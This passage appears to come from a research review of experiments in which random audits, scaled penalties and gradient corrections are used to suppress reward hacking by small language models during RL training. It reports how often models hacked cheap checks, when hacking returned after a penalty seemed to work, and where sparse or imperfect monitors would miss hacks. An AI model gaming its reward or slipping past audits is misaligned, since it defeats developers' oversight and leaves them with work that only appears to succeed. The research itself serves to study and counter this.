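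One run at the 10% budget used a lower reward of −11.5 for a caught hack. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 and stayed low for about 15 steps. It then returned, reaching 10.2% in the last five steps. When the run was continued with a fresh optimizer, hacking rose to 44.9% within ten steps.

This penalty was fixed rather than scaled by $1/p$. At an audit probability of 10%, scaling would have given a caught hack a reward of 3.5 − 6 / 0.1 = −56.5. With random audits, a reward of −11.5 for a caught hack would leave hacking with an expected reward of 2.0, well above the 0.5 for a failure. The result therefore doesn't refute deterrence by a properly scaled penalty. It does show that a penalty can appear to work for a while before hacking returns, so a short run can mislead a developer.

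Standardization also weakened the effect of the heavier penalty. In a fully audited group of 16 with four hacks and twelve failures, the hacks' standardized advantage is −1.68 whether a caught hack receives −2.5 or −11.5. In a group with one hack, three real solutions and twelve failures, the hack's advantage changes from −2.25 to −3.50, although the penalty has grown two and a half times.

Scaling after standardization worked better at the same 10% budget. In one run, Li and colleagues used the low-pass rule and multiplied the change in the audited groups' standardized advantages by 3.1. Late hacking was 0.04%, with 456 audits over the whole run. In another run, the group-level correction applied the full inverse-probability weight of 10, and late hacking was 0.82%, with 540 audits. Li and colleagues did not test an inverse-probability weight at any audit rate below 10%. Each result comes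 from a single seed.

Another LeetCode experiment was designed to compare auditing single answers with auditing whole groups, using random audits at a rate of 40% and a reward of −11.5. This is also the scaled reward at that rate (3.5 − 6 / 0.4), so the runs can also serve as a test of scaled penalties with standardized advantages. With single-answer audits, hacking stayed suppressed in one seed and rose to 13.7% in the other. With whole-group audits, hacking persisted in both seeds.

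The two versions would have had the same expected gradient with centered advantages, but standardization makes their expected gradients differ. As shown earlier, whole-group audits have to cover more than half of the groups whose accepted answers are all hacks, and here they covered only 40%. Single-answer audits spread the catches over more groups, and each catch can also reduce the advantage of uncaught hacks in the same group.

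The average push on hacks predicted fairly well whether a method would suppress hacking. Li and colleagues estimated it from about 1,000 prompts at a run's starting point and used its sign to predict the outcome. They predicted the outcomes of 16 runs in advance and were right about 13. The other three ended between their thresholds for success and failure. Including runs they scored afterward, the sign was right for 33 of 39.

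The size of the average push against hacking was a less reliable guide to the outcome than its sign. In a pilot at a 20% budget, a rule that could audit part of a group had a stronger average push against hacking than the low-pass rule, but late hacking was higher, at 47.8% versus 31.3%. The average push does not account for the directions of the individual gradients, the optimizer or the noise, all of which affect the outcome.

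### Correcting the gradient in a digit task

Moya and colleagues got better results with partial audits, in a simpler task and with a smaller model. They used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2-0.5B on the digit task described earlier, in which copying a partly wrong hint passes the cheap check. They trained only a small adapter, in runs of 20 rounds with 16 answers per round.

Before training, 30.5% of answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were hacks. The following figures were measured after training and averaged over five seeds. The plain correction pushes against audited hacks. The projected correction does the same, but first removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate.

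| Method | Audit probability for accepted answers | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without audits | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Plain correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

At an audit probability of 25%, the projected correction used 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 under full auditing. Correctness did not decline steadily with fewer audits, and the differences between audit rates were about as large as the variation between seeds. The projection sped up learning. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. However, the projection did not improve the final result.

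These results show that frequent corrections of moderate size can work with partial audits. They do not show that a rare penalty of 200 would work, because both corrections have a fixed length, which cancels the factor $1/p$, so large penalties were never tested.

Li and colleagues tried the projected correction in Countdown-Code. When they trained all the parameters of their 3-billion-parameter model, the original version made the policy collapse within a single step. They therefore adapted the projection to how the optimizer rescales each parameter, and chose the size of the correction at a separate starting point.

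With 28% of accepted answers audited, hacking late in training rose to 64.8% under the adapted method, and only 18.1% of answers were correct. The run with unscaled random group audits did better, ending with 50.1% hacks and 40.4% correct answers. Without the projection, hacking was 15.2% and 26.5% of answers were correct. Each version was run with one seed.

Several differences between the studies could explain the failure, including the model, the number of trained parameters, the form of the projection and the correction size. Both methods also leave the hackable reward unchanged, so the correction has to outweigh a continuing push toward hacks. The balance between the correction and that push can differ between tasks.

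Task difficulty may be especially important. In the digit task, the policy can learn to answer almost every problem correctly, so it can replace hacks with solutions and keep its acceptance rate. In Countdown-Code, even the best models solved only about 55% of new problems. When a model can't solve a problem, it can stop hacking only by giving an answer that the basic check rejects. That lowers the acceptance rate, and the projection removes such changes.

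This explanation fits the findings that Countdown-Code had a better result without the projection and that the two versions had similar final results in the digit task. Testing it would require changing the difficulty of the problems while keeping the model and the correction the same.

### Small models, short runs and reliable audits

The largest model in either study has 4 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, no replication of these audit experiments or test with larger models appears to have been published. A larger model might solve more problems honestly and have less to gain from hacking, or it might find hacks that the audits miss.

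The runs by Li and colleagues were also short and began after hacking was common, so audits had many hacks to catch. *Steering RL Training*, a forum post about the LeetCode environment, covers the earlier stage, when hacking is still rare. It trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, starting from a model that hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without countermeasures, hacking emerged after about 80 to 100 steps and reached 79% of answers on evaluation problems. A penalty based on a perfect check of every answer kept hacking near zero throughout the run.

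Hacks would be harder to catch with sparse audits at the start of such a run. With 256 answers per step and a hack rate of 0.09%, the model would produce about one hack every four steps. If the developer audited 28% of accepted answers, it would catch a hack about once every 15 steps. Neither audit study tested whether a scaled penalty can prevent a hack from spreading at this stage.

The experiments also assumed accurate audits. *Steering RL Training* tested the effect of errors by penalizing answers flagged by a simulated monitor that was right about 90% of the time. Hacking averaged 15%, because one run learned to hack. At a simulated accuracy of 70%, the penalties also reduced how well the model learned to program. But a monitor that read the model's internal activity was about 80% accurate and prevented all hacking, so overall accuracy doesn't determine whether a penalty works. These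 monitors checked every answer, so their false alarms did not carry a scaled penalty.

The most important gap between these experiments and a scheme of rare, large penalties is the audit rate. Li and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 3.6 at a 28% audit rate, and used a weight of 10 in their group-level correction at 10%. At 1%, the weight would be 100. If the Countdown-Code runs had started at 1% with the same share of hacks, audits would have caught about 0.65 hacks per batch instead of 18, and would have caught none in about half of the batches. The variance of the penalty would have been about 134 times that under a full audit. In the actual runs it was 4.4 times, and the models already lost accuracy.
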